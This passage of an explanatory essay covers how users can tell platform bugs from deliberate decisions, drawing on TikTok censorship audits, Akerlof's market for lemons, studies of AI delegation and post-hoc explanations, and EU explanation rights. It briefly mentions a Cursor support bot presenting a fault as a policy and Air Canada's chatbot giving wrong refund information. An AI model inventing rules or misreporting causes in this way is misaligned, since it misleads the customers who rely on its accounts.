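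This is the best outside evidence in any of these disputes, because recipes gave the academics a comparison that TikTok didn't control. The academics point out that they couldn't rule out the suppression of a small number of posts and had no access to private messages. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the eight, told NPR that outsiders can't check TikTok's claims about changes to its algorithm, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

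One complaint did concern private messages. Some users couldn't send any that contained the word "Epstein", the name of the late sex offender. OPB's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reports that the app showed them a notice saying it had withheld the message "to protect our community". Other users could send the word, and a spokesman said the company was still looking for the cause. An inconsistent block looks more like a fault than a rule, but the reason in the notice only makes sense for a rule. If it was a fault, TikTok's software presented it as a rule, roughly as Cursor's bot had done.

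Outside tests can also mislead. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) analysed hourly view counts recorded in April 2026 for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three political topics. One side seemed to reach fewer people when all 556,946 observations were pooled (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰), but the difference disappeared when each account was counted only once.

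The tiny p-value came from treating about a hundred hourly readings of the same video as separate videos. The accounts that looked suppressed also had more followers, which lowers views per follower. Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that TikTok wasn't suppressing either side to a moderate or large degree. Too few of the videos were about immigration enforcement to draw conclusions on that topic. The method also wouldn't detect the demotion of single posts, so creators still can't find out what happened to a particular video.

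There is a moral objection to not telling a creator that TikTok demoted her video, even when the platform's rules are good. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) applies the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people under somebody's power need to know the rules so that they can follow them and get mistakes corrected. The creator can't do either if she doesn't know about the demotion.

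### The market for lemons

Economists have long studied what happens when only one side of a deal knows the truth. The classic account is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which a "lemon" is a bad car that looks like a good one.

Suppose that used cars are worth anything from nothing to £10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each is worth half as much again to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they all sell at one price. At £6,000, only people whose cars are worth less than £6,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth £3,000 on average to their owners and £4,500 to buyers, so nobody should pay £6,000. The same thing happens at any price *p*:

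value of the average car to a buyer = 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*

The buyer always pays more than the average car on sale is worth to her. Owners of good cars keep them, and in this extreme case the whole market collapses.

In economics, information asymmetry usually concerns the quality of what someone is buying, whereas the nurse lacks information about the cause of one event. The two are connected because a subscriber who can't tell a bug from a cost cut doesn't know what she will be paying for next month.

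Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested the buyer's side of this with AI systems. Participants did three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. The researchers varied the number of lemons and whether participants saw no information about the systems, an accuracy score for each, or both an accuracy score and a score for the quality of the data behind each system.

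People who saw no scores used the AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Seeing an accuracy score didn't lead people to delegate more decisions, but it helped them choose better systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. The benefit shrank when most systems were bad. Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. As a result, they earned about 20 per cent less than they could have by always delegating.

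So disclosure improved people's choices, but they still trusted good systems less than they should have. The experiment couldn't show whether honest sellers leave the market, which is the other half of Akerlof's argument. Its scores were also always accurate.

Real companies write their own disclosures. Erlei and colleagues describe an older economic argument that this shouldn't matter if customers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing. The best company publishes its records, customers suspect the companies that don't, the next best publishes to escape suspicion, and so on until only the worst stays silent. In practice, companies disclose selectively, delay bad news or bury it in complicated documents. Few customers will read a paragraph published in a 319-page system card.

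### Which explanation suits the company?

A company may prefer to call a system's behaviour a bug or a deliberate choice, depending on what it stands to lose. If customers suspect greed or political bias, calling it a bug makes the company look careless but well-meaning. If a fault would mean refunds or repairs, it is cheaper to say the system was designed that way. Customers know this, so they discount whichever explanation suits the company better.

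Suppose a customer thinks that a bug and a secret cut are equally likely, and the company says it was a bug. In this invented example, the company would say so with probability 0.95 if there was a bug, and with probability 0.6 if there was a cut that nobody could discover. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, so the customer's confidence in the bug rises only from 50 to 61 per cent. If the risk of exposure lowered the 0.6 to 0.05, the same statement would raise that confidence to 95 per cent. Honest companies therefore benefit from anything that makes lying riskier, just as owners of good cars would benefit from a reliable inspection.

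A company can also mislead people without saying anything false. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) examines explanations generated after a model has made a prediction, in situations where the explainer's interests conflict with the recipient's. It argues that such a prediction has many possible explanations and no single correct one, so the company can choose among them. The company wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest, and this freedom lets it get both without trying to defeat any particular explanation method.

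Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who would have got it with £4,000 more income, two more years at her current address, or a different postcode. The bank could truthfully give her any of these reasons. It tells her about the income because she can hardly object to that, while the postcode might start an argument about discrimination.

The argument is strongest where several causes contributed. A depth sensor has either failed or not, and a manufacturer that blames a working sensor is lying. But after the decline in Claude Code, Anthropic could have truthfully reported the deletion bug and left out the lower default. It reported both, which counts in its favour because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing decision. By then, though, users already knew about the lower default.

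### Audits, repeat customers and penalties

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that outsiders can test a system without relying on the company's explanation of it. The TikTok analysis did this with public data. An auditor with access to the bank's model could change the postcode and see whether the refusal turned into an approval. Independent access helps most, because a company that chooses what the auditor sees regains some of its freedom to choose the explanation.

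Another reply is that companies and customers deal with each other repeatedly. Cursor and Anthropic both lost subscribers, or at least heard from people who said they had left. The fear of this should keep companies honest, provided that customers usually blame the right ones. Let *L* be the cost of being blamed for a secret cut, *a* the probability of blame if the company makes the cut, *b* the probability of blame if it doesn't, and *G* what the cut would save. A company that cares only about money will refrain if

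(*a* − *b*) × *L* > *G*

Suppose blame costs a company £50 million. If customers blame guilty companies half the time and innocent ones 40 per cent of the time, guilt adds only £5 million to the expected cost, so a cut that saves £10 million is profitable. If an audit changes those figures to 90 and 10 per cent, guilt adds £40 million and the cut loses money.

The academics who studied TikTok make the same point without algebra, and call it the "Suspect's Dividend". If people will accuse a company of something anyway, the company may as well do it and collect the benefits. A false accusation of censorship therefore does some harm, even if the company deserves no sympathy, because the accusation raises *b*.

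Penalties discourage false statements by making it worse to be caught, and they don't always require an intention to deceive. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about refunds from the airline's chatbot. Most users lose far less than an airfare when a chatbot gets worse for a fortnight, so few will sue. Fines and group claims are more realistic threats, but somebody still has to establish that the statement was false, which usually requires access to the company's records.

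### What EU law requires

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that whoever governs people through opaque systems owes the whole community an explanation. The explanation must be good enough for reasonably competent members to determine that the power over them is legitimate. European law mostly gives rights to individuals instead, and ties those rights to particular kinds of decision.

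The Digital Services Act has applied to online services generally since February 2024. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking its terms. Demoting a post counts as a restriction, and the Act's preamble mentions shadow banning. The statement must include the facts and the rule the service relied on, any use of automation in the decision, and how to appeal. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that X, formerly Twitter, had breached this article by restricting a user's account without properly telling him why.

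Article 17 doesn't cover an outage, because the service hasn't restricted anything under its rules. If a creator's views collapse and she receives no statement of reasons, she can rule out a penalty for breaking the rules only by assuming that the platform obeyed the law. Even then, the cause could be a glitch or an ordinary change in ranking.

If a platform's software wrongly flags a post, the user gets a statement that gives the wrong reason. She can complain under Article 20, and the platform must reverse its decision if her complaint shows that the decision was unfounded. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring an admission of error, but the platform can still concede that the post broke no rule without saying whether a moderator misjudged it or a program failed.

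In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how the General Data Protection Regulation applies to automated decisions about people. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that a person in her position is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving her a complicated formula is not. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

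The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that doesn't match what happened, so the ruling in effect requires a faithful explanation. Such an explanation can expose a mistake, such as the company counting somebody else's debts. But the customer has to spot the mistake herself, because the company has to describe what it did but doesn't have to say whether it was right.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and rest on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 depends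 on those rules to determine which systems it covers, so delaying them would also weaken the right in practice. Even without a delay, the right wouldn't help the nurse, because robots that deliver supplies aren't on the list of high-risk systems it covers.

None of the three obliges a company to say that a decision was an error. It isn't clear that they cover a chatbot that gives a subscriber weaker answers, since she hasn't posted anything and nobody has assessed her for a job or a loan. Because a platform must give a statement of reasons for a decision but not for a glitch, it has a small incentive to call a demotion a glitch. EU consumer law limits this by prohibiting traders from giving consumers false information that is likely to affect what they buy. But a customer who suspects that the glitch was a decision would still need evidence from inside the company to prove it.
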